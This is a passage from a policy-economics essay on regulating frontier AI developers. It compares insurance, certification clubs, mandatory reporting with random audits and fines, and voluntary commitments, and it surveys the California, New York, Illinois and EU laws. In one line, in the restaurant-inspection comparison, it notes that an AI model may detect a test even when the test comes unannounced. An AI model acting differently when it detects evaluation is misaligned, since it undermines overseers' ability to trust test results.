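The insurer's incentive to inspect shrinks when the harm is rare and very large. Suppose the same average of 50 comes from a 1% chance of a harm of 5,000, and the policy pays at most 500. The insurer's expected loss on an unsafe developer is then only 5, so the inspection is no longer worth buying. Most of the harm falls on the victims, or on a developer that may be bankrupt. An insurer could also collect premiums for many years before the first large claim, and a badly run one might win customers with low prices and hope the claim never came. A government that relied on insurers to check AI developers would have to set high minimum cover and make sure the insurers could pay.

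## Mandatory reporting, audits and penalties

A reporting law also covers developers that would never join a club, and it can impose larger penalties. A club can do little more than withhold the premium, which is at most 100 in the running example, but a fine can be several times as large.

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) says developers could report current and planned training runs, safety test results, accidents and near misses, and safeguards. Only governments would see the commercially sensitive details of how a developer builds its models. Other developers and independent experts would also see information about risks and safeguards, but developers would receive it only if they contributed reports themselves. Kolt and colleagues expect this scrutiny to push less careful developers to spend more on safety. That seems unlikely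 unless somebody checks the reports and false ones are penalized heavily.

### Checking only some of the reports

Robert Townsend's *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (1979) considers a lender who must pay to inspect a borrower's books to learn how much the business has earned. If the lender must fix in advance which claims always lead to an inspection, the best contract sets a fixed repayment and has the lender inspect only when the borrower claims to be unable to pay. This resembles an ordinary loan with a bankruptcy procedure. The lender doesn't need to inspect the books of a borrower who repays in full, because that borrower has gained nothing by lying.

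Townsend found that a lender can save money by checking only the claims that benefit the borrower. AI developers benefit from claiming that their systems are safe, and nearly all of them will do so, so this rule alone would save very little. But Townsend also found that random inspection can be cheaper than guaranteed inspection, because the chance of being inspected already gives a borrower a reason to tell the truth.

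Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, calculate how many random audits are enough to deter false claims. Their motivating cases are welfare benefits and loans, not AI. In one example, applicants receive 1 for reporting the lower of two categories and 2 for reporting the higher, and the penalty for a false claim is 4. Lying gains an applicant 1, so auditing a quarter of the higher claims removes the expected profit. If the penalty were 8, auditing an eighth would be enough.

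The model assumes that an audit always exposes a lie, and that there are too many applicants for any one to affect the overall pattern of reports. But frontier AI has few developers, and audits of them can miss a great deal.

### What a penalty does to investment

Suppose a law requires every developer in the running example to make the safety investment and report on it. Preparing the report costs 5. The state audits 30% of developers at random, and audits catch 80% of the shirkers they examine, so a shirker has a 24% chance of being caught. A shirker that is caught loses its premium and pays a penalty of 400. Admitting that it had not invested would bring the same penalty for certain, so every shirker claims to have invested.

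Let μ be the share of safe developers among those that the audits haven't caught. Buyers pay 100μ extra for these developers' systems, so a shirker has a 24% chance of losing 400 + 100μ. A developer therefore invests if

c ≤ 0.24 × (400 + 100μ).

The penalty alone contributes 96 to this cutoff. The rest depends on μ, which depends on how many developers invest. If about 55% invest, the other 45% shirk, and roughly 34% of all developers shirk and escape detection. About 62% of the developers that buyers still trust are then safe. Setting μ to 0.62 in the formula gives a cutoff of about 111. About 55% of developers have costs below that, which matches the assumed share, so the buyers' belief is correct.

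This is more than the 50% that would invest if buyers could see safety for free. The threat of a fine can make a developer spend 111 on safety, whereas buyers will never pay more than 100 for it.

The cost of the report doesn't affect the result, because every developer pays it whether or not it invests. A certifier's fee can affect it, because a safe developer can avoid the fee by not applying. Reports still cost society 5 per developer, plus the cost of the audits.

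Without the penalty, the same audits would not sustain any investment. A shirker would risk only a 24% chance of losing the premium, so investing would never be worth more than 24. Even if buyers began by trusting everyone, only 12% of developers would invest. Buyers would notice and pay less, and the share investing would keep falling until nobody did.

To reach the efficient share of 75%, the state needs a penalty of about 545. It could use a smaller one if it audited more developers:

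| Share of developers audited | Share of shirkers caught | Penalty at which 75% invest |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 1,800 |
| 30% | 24% | 545 |
| 100% | 80% | 94 |

Most of the effect doesn't depend on buyers. If the reports and audit results were secret, and buyers paid a detected shirker as much as any other developer, the penalty of 400 would still lead 48% of developers to invest. A government can therefore keep sensitive reports confidential without losing much of the incentive, provided it imposes the penalty.

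Large penalties make auditors' mistakes expensive. If auditors wrongly failed one safe developer in twenty, safe developers would pay an average of 6 each in undeserved fines, and the share that invests would fall from 55% to 52%.

The example also assumes that no developer leaves the market. With a penalty of 400, a developer whose safety cost is above 111 is about 54 worse off than without the law, so it might stop selling if its ordinary profits were below that amount. Tsoy warns that a very strict safety standard could drive an AI provider out of the market.

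### Punishing lies and punishing unsafe systems

A law might require only an honest report. A developer that hasn't invested could then say so without penalty, but buyers wouldn't pay it a premium. The size of the penalty determines which kind of law works better. The table assumes the same audits as before.

| Penalty | Share that invests if the law requires the investment | Share that invests if the law requires only an honest report |
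|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 200 | 28% | 32% |
| 400 | 55% | 50% |
| 545 | 75% | 50% |

Under the honesty law, a penalty of about 317 is enough to make lying unprofitable. Every developer that claims to be safe is then telling the truth, buyers pay the full 100, and half of developers invest. A higher penalty has no further effect because no developer is lying. An honesty law can therefore close the information gap, but not the external-harm gap.

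With a penalty of 200, the honesty law does slightly better because some shirkers admit that they haven't invested, so buyers can trust safety claims more. Under the other law, admitting this is expensive, so all shirkers claim to be safe.

### Penalties that developers cannot pay

A developer can't pay a fine larger than what it has. If no developer in the example could pay more than 200, a penalty of 400 would have the same effect as one of 200, and only 28% would invest where the law requires it. To bring the share back to 55%, the state would have to audit about 52% of developers instead of 30%.

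Lawyers call a company that can't pay for the harm it causes **judgment-proof**. The problem is worst for a developer that is running out of money, because it has little left to lose and may need an early launch to survive. A rich company can create the same problem deliberately by putting a risky model in a subsidiary with few assets.

A government could require insurance, fine executives as well as companies, or stop a developer from selling its model. A sales ban can deter even a developer with no assets, because it takes away future income. Officials may be reluctant to impose a ban, though, if thousands of businesses already depend on the model.

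### Why a duty to disclose can discourage testing

So far, we have assumed that each developer knows whether its system is safe. In practice, developers have to run tests to find out, and requiring them to publish the results discourages testing, as in the earlier example of firms that could test in secret.

In *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (2012), A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell argue that mandatory disclosure is better than voluntary disclosure if firms have the same information under both, because consumers can use what they learn. But firms gather more information when they can withhold bad news, so voluntary disclosure can sometimes leave society better off.

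Suppose, for illustration, that 60 of 100 developers would test under a voluntary rule, and that half of those would find a serious fault and not disclose it. The public would see 30 results. If compulsory disclosure cut the number of developers that test to 20, the public would see only 20. Developers would also find 20 fewer faults, some of which they might have fixed quietly.

Polinsky and Shavell found that it makes no difference whether disclosure is mandatory or voluntary under strict liability, where a firm pays for all the harm its product causes even if it was careful. Buyers who expect full compensation don't need to know the risk. Strict liability is little help, though, when nobody can trace an AI harm to a developer, or when the harm costs more than the developer owns.

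A duty to test is a more direct answer, because developers can no longer avoid learning about faults by choosing not to test. It should also be fairly cheap to enforce, since skipping a test saves much less than skipping the whole safety investment, and a missing test record is easier to spot than a hidden fault. For example, if a test costs 10, and the state audits 30% of developers and always notices a missing test, any penalty above about 33 makes skipping the test unprofitable.

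The obvious loophole is to run a test too weak to find anything. To close it, a law has to specify which tests count or let someone other than the developer decide.

### Restaurant hygiene grades

The best-known evidence that compulsory disclosure improves quality comes from restaurants in Los Angeles County. In 1998, the county began giving each restaurant a card to display with its inspection grade. A score of 90 or more out of 100 earned an A, 80 to 89 a B, and 70 to 79 a C. Some cities in the county required restaurants to post the card, while others made posting optional.

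In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie found that inspection scores rose after the cards were introduced, including in cities where posting was voluntary. Customers also began to respond to hygiene. Revenue rose by 5.7% at restaurants with an A and 0.7% at those with a B, and fell by about 1% at those with a C. Hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by about 20% compared with the rest of California.

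Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader collected more data and refuted the last result in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019). They found that the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had struck Southern California shortly before the cards appeared, which made the later fall in admissions look like an effect of the grades. Admissions fell in the same way in other counties in the region that had not changed how they graded restaurants.

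The findings of higher scores and a change in revenue still stand. But scores can rise because kitchens become cleaner or because inspectors become more generous, and the hospital data were the main reason to believe that the cards had protected anyone's health. The study now gives stronger support to the claim that customers respond to a simple grade than to the claim that disclosure makes a product safer.

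Restaurants are also much easier to inspect than AI models. An inspector can put a thermometer in the fridge, and the same checklist works for thousands of kitchens, whereas examiners of AI models don't yet agree on what their checklist should contain. Surprise inspections largely stop restaurants from tidying up just for the visit, but a model may detect a test even when it comes without warning. Diners also have a strong personal reason to avoid a restaurant graded C, while buyers of AI have less reason to care about a risk that falls on strangers.

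The dispute over hospital admissions suggests that the effect of an AI safety law will be hard to measure. Los Angeles had thousands of restaurants and a steady flow of patients, and researchers still attributed the aftermath of an outbreak to the policy. AI has only a handful of developers and catastrophes are very rare, so accident statistics will probably be little help in judging whether a law is working.

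### When a weak rule is worse than none

Even a rule that everyone obeys can reduce safety if it applies to the wrong company. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds a general-purpose AI model and a second company that adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening. The two agree how to share the revenue, which rises with the safety of the finished product. The developer then decides how much safety to build in, and the second company decides how much to add. Each pays for the safety it contributes, and the cost is the square of the amount.

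Suppose the companies split the revenue evenly. With the numbers from the paper's simplest example, each contributes 0.25, so the product has a safety level of 0.5 and each earns a profit of 0.1875.

Now suppose a regulator requires the second company to sell a product with a safety level of at least 0.4. The product is already safer than that, but the developer can now contribute nothing to safety and rely on the law to make the second company meet the requirement alone. The developer's revenue falls from 0.25 to 0.2, but it no longer has any safety costs, so its profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.2. The second company's profit falls to 0.04, and the product's safety falls from 0.5 to 0.4.

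| | Developer's contribution | Second company's contribution | Safety of the product | Developer's profit | Second company's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Second company must reach 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| Developer must reach 0.5, second company 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Without the rule, the second company would have added 0.25 however little the developer did, so a developer that contributed nothing would have had a worse product and half the revenue. The rule protects it from most of that loss. With these numbers, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 has the same effect, while a lower one is too weak to tempt the developer to contribute nothing. Laufer and colleagues prove that, with costs of this form, some weak minimum backfires whenever both companies receive part of the revenue.

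The last row shows that stricter rules on both companies can double the product's safety and leave both better off. A private promise couldn't achieve this, because once the developer had done its part, the second company would gain by adding less safety than it had promised. Laufer and colleagues suggest this may be one reason AI companies sometimes ask for regulation.

In Tsoy's model of an AI provider and its business customers, a minimum standard never reduces safety. He attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues' cost function and to their simpler treatment of competition and bargaining. His own formulas suggest two more specific reasons:

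- His customers have a target level of safety and make up any shortfall themselves. A minimum below that target therefore changes nothing, even if the provider does no safety work. In the other model, the second company adds a fixed amount to whatever it receives.
- His provider negotiates its fees after it has invested. If it does less, its customers have to spend more on safety and will pay less for the model, so the provider bears part of the cost. In the other model, the companies have already agreed how to split the revenue.

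Real contracts could resemble either model. The first difference probably matters more for frontier AI, because it depends on whether a customer can fix what the developer left undone. A medical software company can train an AI system to give better advice about doses, but it can't do much if the developer left the system vulnerable to theft. Both models assume that companies obey the rule or face penalties large enough to make them obey, so neither accounts for cheating.

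The result is a reason to avoid putting a weak duty only on the businesses that adapt AI models, but it is not evidence against regulating developers. Laufer wrote in Fast Company Middle East that the model doesn't measure the effect of any existing law.

### What the current laws punish

The main American laws on frontier AI apply to the developers themselves. The first was the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), or SB 53. It covers catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they manage these risks. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), they must also publish the results of their risk assessments and say whether outside evaluators took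 part. Roughly every three months, they must tell a state agency about the risks from models they use internally. Developers that already put the public information in their system cards don't have to publish it again.

A developer violates California's SB 53 if it fails to publish a required document, fails to report a serious incident, makes a forbidden false statement or doesn't follow its own framework. Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025) gives the maximum penalty as $1 million per violation. An earlier version of the bill would have allowed $10 million, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. Legislators added an exemption for false statements that a developer made reasonably and in good faith. The exemption protects developers who make honest mistakes, but a developer that shirks its safety work could also use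 it as a defence.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will impose similar duties from 1 January 2027. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, her office said that developers would have to report serious incidents within 72 hours and could pay up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Bommasani and colleagues noted in June 2025 that New York and Illinois were considering annual outside audits, but New York's final law doesn't require them.

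Illinois requires audits under SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026. Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) says that developers must also report serious incidents within 72 hours and send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use. These reporting duties start in January 2027, and the framework and audit requirements start a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* gives the same maximum penalties as those in New York's law.

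Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audits as a move from self-reporting to independent verification. The audits are independent, but their scope is narrow. According to DLA Piper (2026), the auditor checks whether the developer complied with the law's framework requirements, reports any failures and makes recommendations. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* defines a framework as a developer's documented procedures for managing catastrophic risks. An audit could therefore confirm that a developer had followed its procedures without showing that they were strict enough to make its models safe.

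Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, including with simulated attacks, assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents. The European Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so. Since August 2026, it has also been able to fine these developers, including for giving misleading information or refusing access to a model. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

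A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives developers one way to show that they comply with the Act, which binds them whether or not they sign. Developers that sign the code's safety chapter promise to send the Commission a framework and a report on each of their most capable models. They also promise to use independent evaluators, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified.

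| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) | European Union (AI Act) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, audits from January 2028 | Duties August 2025, fines August 2026 |
| Main reports | Framework, risk assessments, incidents | Framework, risk assessments, incidents | Framework, risk assessments, incidents | Technical documents, incidents; framework and model reports under the code |
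| Required outside check | None | None | Annual independent audit | Commission can evaluate models; outside evaluators under the code |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The American penalties look very small compared with the sums in the running example. If the state caught 24% of shirkers and fined them $1 million each, about one developer in 700 would invest, and a $3 million fine would raise that to about one in 230. The example's safety premium of $100 million is invented, and a real developer might commit several violations or face lawsuits and lost customers after a fine. Even so, these fines alone are unlikely to persuade a large company to delay a valuable product.

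The EU's maximum fines rise with a company's turnover. A company would need a turnover of about $18 billion a year for a 3% limit to reach the $545 million penalty that produced efficient investment in the example. A start-up with a dangerous model and few sales would face a much lower limit, and might not be able to pay even that.

The laws also differ in what they penalize. The American states mostly punish developers for hiding information or breaking their own published rules, so their laws are closer to the honesty law in the example than to one that requires the investment. A developer can reduce its legal risk by promising less, although cautious customers may notice. The EU requires developers to test their models and reduce serious risks regardless of what they have promised, but the Commission still has to decide how much reduction is enough.

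## The three schemes compared under the same assumptions

With the same examination and developers, mandatory reporting backed by a large fine produces more safety investment and a larger net gain to society than a strict club. That ranking depends on the size of the fine, and a mandate with no penalty does worse than having no scheme.

### Net gains side by side

An examination costs 25 and catches 80% of shirkers, whether a club or the state carries it out. The club examines every applicant. The state examines 30% of developers, requires every developer to file a report costing 5, and fines the shirkers it catches 400. The loose label is the lax one described earlier, which costs 2 and passes 80% of shirkers.

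If a share s of developers invests, the benefit averaged over all developers is 150s. The investing developers' costs are spread evenly from 0 to 200s, so they spend an average of 100s each, or 100s² averaged over all developers. The net gain is therefore 150s − 100s², minus the cost of running the scheme. It excludes fines because they only move money from developers to the state.

| Scheme | Share that invests (s) | 150s − 100s² | Cost of reports and examinations | Net gain per developer |
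|---|---|---|---|---|
| No scheme | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Loose label, all buyers reason correctly | 0.25% | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| Loose label, half the buyers trust it | 5.3% | 7.7 | 2 | 5.7 |
| Strict club | 37.5% | 42.2 | 9.4 | 32.8 |
| Mandatory reporting, no penalty | 0% | 0 | 12.5 | −12.5 |
| Mandatory reporting, penalty of 400 | 55% | 52.4 | 12.5 | 39.9 |
| Efficient level, if safety could be seen and secured for free | 75% | 56.25 | 0 | 56.25 |

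The club costs 25 to run for each developer that applies, and 37.5% of developers apply. The mandate costs 5 per report plus an average of 7.5 per developer for audits, because the state pays 25 each to have 30% of developers audited.

The average developer gains about 14 from the club, because members keep part of the premium and non-members can ignore the club, but loses about 23 under the mandate, mostly in fines. The industry would therefore probably prefer clubs even where the mandate is better for society.

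The mandate's lead also depends on how much harm to outsiders a safe system prevents. If that were less than about 10, instead of the assumed 50, the club would have the larger net gain, because the fine would push developers into safety work barely worth its cost. If it were 300, the mandate's net gain would be 179, compared with 127 for the club.

### Weaker examinations, dearer audits and smaller fines

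Suppose examinations catch only 40% of shirkers. The club's fee of 25 no longer keeps them out, because a 60% chance of a certificate worth 100 is worth 60. Shirkers apply until the certificate's value falls to about 42, which leaves a safe developer with 17 after the fee. Only about 8% of developers then invest, and the club's net gain falls to 4.9. Under the mandate, a shirker's chance of being caught falls from 24% to 12%, so about 26% invest and the net gain is 19.4.

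Both schemes can make up for a weak examination by putting more money at risk. The club would get back to 37.5% if applicants also left a deposit of 87.5, which they would lose if they failed. The state would need to raise its fine from 400 to about 866 to get back to 55%. Given how little anyone knows about what AI audits miss, a weak examination seems a more realistic worry than the exact ranking in the table.

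The next table varies the fine and again assumes that examinations catch 80%. Its last column shows the state audit cost above which the club does better, assuming the club's examination still costs 25.

| Fine | Share that invests under the mandate | Mandate's net gain, audits at 25 | The club does better if a state audit costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | −12.5 | 0 |
| 200 | 28% | 21.7 | 0 |
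| 300 | 42% | 32.7 | 25 |
| 400 | 55% | 39.9 | 49 |
| 545 | 75% | 43.8 | 61 |

If an audit costs 25, the club and the mandate do equally well at a fine of about 300. If the fine is below about 230, the club does better even if state audits are free. If it is below about 62, the mandate is worse than doing nothing, because reports and audits cost more than the value of the investment they produce. The maximum fines in New York and Illinois are far below all of these figures, though real reports may also cost much less than $5 million.

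If audits become more expensive for everyone, the club's net gain falls more than the mandate's, because the club examines all its members and the fee deters some developers from joining. At 50 per examination, the net gain is 18.8 for the club and 32.4 for the mandate.

A state that can't collect large fines could audit more developers, but audits are an expensive substitute. If no developer could pay more than 94, the state could still reach 75% investment by auditing everyone, for a net gain of 26. No other audit rate would raise the net gain above 28, so the club would be the better scheme.

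This comparison doesn't account for developers that leave the market. Tsoy notes that strict safety rules may also slow AI adoption by cutting the profits of businesses that use it, which would be another drawback of the mandate if the technology is beneficial.

### Few developers, a race, and harm too large for any fine

With only a few developers, the shares in the table become probabilities. If there are five, with independently drawn safety costs, there is a 10% chance that none joins the club and a 2% chance that none invests under the mandate. The ranking stays the same, but a government could be unlucky with either scheme. Each developer's choice would also affect what buyers thought of the others, which the example leaves out.

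A race to release first hurts the club more than the mandate. Suppose a developer that takes time over safety loses sales in proportion to the share of rivals that don't, up to 40 if none of them do. The share of developers that invest in safety then falls from 37.5% to 22% under the club and from 55% to 42% under the mandate. The state can offset this effect by raising the fine to about 474. The club has no similar option because it can't make buyers pay more than 100.

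There is some experimental evidence that rivals' behaviour matters in this way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants' choices depended on what their opponent had just done and on the state of the race. A simplified model of the same game has a cautious equilibrium, in which each side stays safe while the other does, but it is unique only when the maximum private risk from unsafe development is very high (0.9). At low and intermediate levels, the equilibrium strategies are unsafe. A developer's promise to be careful is therefore probably weakest when that developer has fallen behind.

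If a single unsafe system could cause a catastrophe, the schemes should be compared by the chance that at least one developer is unsafe, not by average net gains. With five developers, that chance is 99% under the club, 95% under the mandate, and 76% even at the "efficient" level of 75% investment.

Fines can't do much about this, because no developer could pay for harm on that scale. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models companies that bear only part of the harm caused by the AI they deploy. The smaller a company's share of the harm, the less it spends on verification, and it spends nothing if it bears none. The paper recommends strict liability, compulsory insurance and audit trails, but insurance would have the same problem with a loss that no insurer could pay.

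Examining every system before release, with the power to block the release, works better here because it doesn't depend on what the developer can pay. If 75% of developers invested and the examination caught 80% of the unsafe systems, the chance that at least one of the five released an unsafe system would fall from 76% to 23%. That is still far too high if the harm is a catastrophe, so the accuracy of the examination would matter more than anything else in the scheme. The examination would also have to cover models that companies use only internally.

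### Self-regulation to head off a law

Developers that prefer a club to a mandate may set up a club to avoid the mandate. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett, 2000) models this strategy for firms that pollute. The firms first decide how far to cut pollution voluntarily, and consumers then decide whether to organise a campaign for a law. If consumers organise, both sides lobby and the government sets a standard. Firms can prevent the campaign by cutting pollution enough that a law would no longer be worth the effort of organising.

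The running example shows how this might be good for everyone involved. The mandate saves outsiders 27.7 per developer, and the club saves them 18.8. Suppose a campaign for the mandate would cost outsiders 15. Without the club, they would campaign. With the club in place, the mandate would save them only about 9 more, so they would not. Society gets 32.8 from the club, compared with 24.9 from the mandate after the cost of the campaign. If the campaign cost only 5, outsiders would campaign despite the club, and society would get 34.9 after that cost.

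Maxwell and colleagues likewise find that, under some conditions, successful self-regulation leaves both firms and consumers better off once the costs of influencing policy are counted. They also found that toxic releases fell faster in American states where more people belonged to conservation groups, which they used as a measure of the threat of regulation. These states may differ in other ways, such as in what local customers and employees will tolerate, so this is only moderately good evidence that the threat caused the faster decline.

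The good result depends on outsiders knowing what the firms have done. If the industry sets up a loose label and the public mistakes it for a strict club, outsiders still call off their campaign at a cost of 15, but society gets 0.1 instead of 24.9. This harmful version of pre-emption is a more serious possibility in AI than in factory pollution, because people can at least measure the chemicals that leave a factory.

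### Whether firms keep promises made under threat

A threat of law may get firms to make promises they don't keep. Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied this in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), using American industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Some had committed to police themselves under a federal programme that reduces penalties for companies that find and report their own violations. Short and Toffel compared how these facilities later behaved under different kinds of enforcement.

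Facilities were more likely to follow through on their commitment if regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and also if they had made it without an explicit threat. Those with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to follow through. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can't replace ordinary enforcement.

The facilities chose whether to make the commitment, and regulators chose which ones to inspect, so the study can't rule out that closely watched facilities differed in some other way. More inspections also uncover more violations, which complicates any measure based on recorded violations. Air pollution rules are old and fairly specific, but a regulator watching an AI developer would often have no agreed standard for judging the developer's conduct.

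Still, the study does not fit the pre-emption model well. An explicit threat may persuade firms to take part, but firms that took part without one were better at keeping their commitments. General surveillance of the whole industry avoids this conflict because it doesn't single out any firm. The finding about poor compliers is especially discouraging for voluntary AI schemes, because the public most needs to be able to rely on promises from the developers with the worst records.

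### Promises that become binding

A government could punish unsafe conduct only by developers that had promised to be safe. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models this in a race between two teams. In each round, a team can take precautions, which cost money and slow it down, or skip them. The team that finishes first wins a large prize, or the two share it if they tie, but a winner that skipped precautions may suffer a disaster and lose everything. The model follows a population of 100 players who tend to copy whoever is doing well.

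In the main example, skipping precautions makes a team 1.5 times as fast. If the chance of disaster is below one third, two careless teams earn more on average than two careful ones, because the extra speed more than makes up for the prizes lost to disaster. Between one third and about 78%, both teams would be better off careful, but they still drift into carelessness to avoid being beaten. Above 78%, the danger is enough to keep them careful.

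| Chance of disaster | Better for the two teams | No sanctions | Sanctions on all careless teams | Sanctions only on teams that promised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Careless | Careless | Too careful, if punishment is cheap and effective | Careless |
| 33% to 78% | Careful | Careless | Often careless, if punishment is inefficient | Mostly more careful than under general sanctions |
| Above 78% | Careful | Careful | Careful | Careful |

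The promise takes effect only if both teams make it. If a team breaks it, either its rival or an outside institution slows that team down. A rival that does this may lose some speed too. In the main version, teams willing to promise also skip precautions when their rival won't promise, so a team that refuses can't take advantage of a careful opponent. The scheme appeals to regulators because they don't need to know the chance of disaster in advance. If the risk is low, teams decline to promise and carry on.

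Han and colleagues judge outcomes only by how the two teams fare. This matters a great deal for AI safety because a disaster can also harm outsiders. At a 30% chance of disaster, carelessness raises the teams' average earnings by 5%. If each disaster also did outsiders harm worth more than about a ninth of the prize, that harm would outweigh the gain, and letting teams opt out would be a mistake. They also assume that whoever imposes the sanction can see that a team broke its promise, so their model has no false-pass rate. The model covers two teams in a short race dominated by one prize, although Han and colleagues expect the same qualitative results with more teams.

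The idea carries over to the running example, with imperfect audits. Suppose joining a scheme is voluntary, but members must report (at a cost of 5), the state audits 30% of them, and members found shirking pay a fine. Members cover the costs, which come to 12.5 each. A shirker that joined would have a 76% chance of keeping the premium of 100, so a fine of about 265 is enough to keep it out. The 44% of developers with costs up to 87.5 join, and the net gain is 41.0.

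This is slightly better than the mandate, with a smaller fine and fewer developers investing. Much of the mandate's advantage over the club therefore came from random audits backed by fines, which a voluntary scheme can also use if the law will enforce them. Compulsion matters more as harm to outsiders grows. The mandate is ahead again once a safe system saves outsiders more than about 59, and at 300 it leads by 179 to 150.

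Excusing certified developers from state audits is a less promising combination. Like protection from lawsuits, it would draw shirkers back to the examination, because a one in five chance of passing would be worth about 39 to them and cost 25. The state would do better to keep auditing certified developers at random.

### Starting with voluntary schemes, or waiting for a law

Voluntary schemes can start sooner. Papakonstantinou and colleagues argue that certification can give buyers and regulators some basis for their decisions while legislation is still being developed. They treat it as one layer of a system in which the law still sets the minimum. The objection is that certification may also remove the pressure to legislate.

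A club or label could do more harm than good if it delayed the mandate for long enough. This comparison treats the net gains as yearly figures and assumes that the mandate would take three years to arrive if nobody did anything in the meantime. A strict club that started today would produce a gain of 98 per developer over those three years. Each year of delay to the mandate would reduce that gain by 7, so the club would have to delay it by almost 14 years to do more harm than good. A loose label that nobody trusted would reach that point with a delay of a few days, and one that fooled half the buyers would reach it at six months. If examinations caught only 40% of shirkers, the strict club would reach it at about a year.

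The evidence conflicts on whether voluntary schemes delay laws. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2018), Neil Malhotra, Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz ran experiments with voters, activists and government officials. Fairly modest voluntary environmental programmes made all three groups less supportive of stricter rules.

Kim, Macey and Underhill (2023), in *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?*, found little sign that companies' voluntary efforts reduce public support for regulation. They told some of their more than 2,800 American participants about real company efforts, such as Coca-Cola's pledges on plastic waste and Walmart's on insecticides that harm bees. The Coca-Cola pledges had no significant effect on support for a law on bottle deposits. The Walmart pledges raised support for regulation by about 3 points out of 100. People who read about Walmart's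 efforts were more likely to think that the problem was already being solved, but also that the company wouldn't fight a law, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

Kim and colleagues also repeated the earlier experiment on industry-wide action. They found no effect in the full sample, and a drop of less than 2 points among participants who had taken in what they read. So the public probably doesn't become complacent easily. But they didn't test activists or officials, and they say we can learn little from their results about firms that lobby regulators directly. Few voters follow the details of AI audits, so the opinions of officials and activists may well matter more in this field.

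Delay could also make a later law more expensive to enforce. *Cutting Corners or Saving Lives?* (2026) models drug companies that copy whatever is profitable. In the model, an industry that has almost abandoned compliance needs a somewhat larger incentive to recover within a given time than it would have needed to stay compliant. The paper only suggests that the same might be true of the AI industry.

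Waiting has an advantage if people use the time to learn what share of shirkers audits catch. A government that believed audits caught 80% would set the fine at 400 and expect 55% of developers to invest. If audits actually caught 40%, only 26% would invest, and the government might not find out for years. A club could measure the rate beforehand by slipping systems with known faults into its examinations and publishing how many passed. The government could then use that rate to set the fine. Clubs have no obvious reason to publish an embarrassing figure, so a government that supported one would need to make publication a condition of its support. It could also set an end date so that legislators have to look at the results before deciding whether to continue. Connecticut has done this with its pilot, which closes in June 2030.
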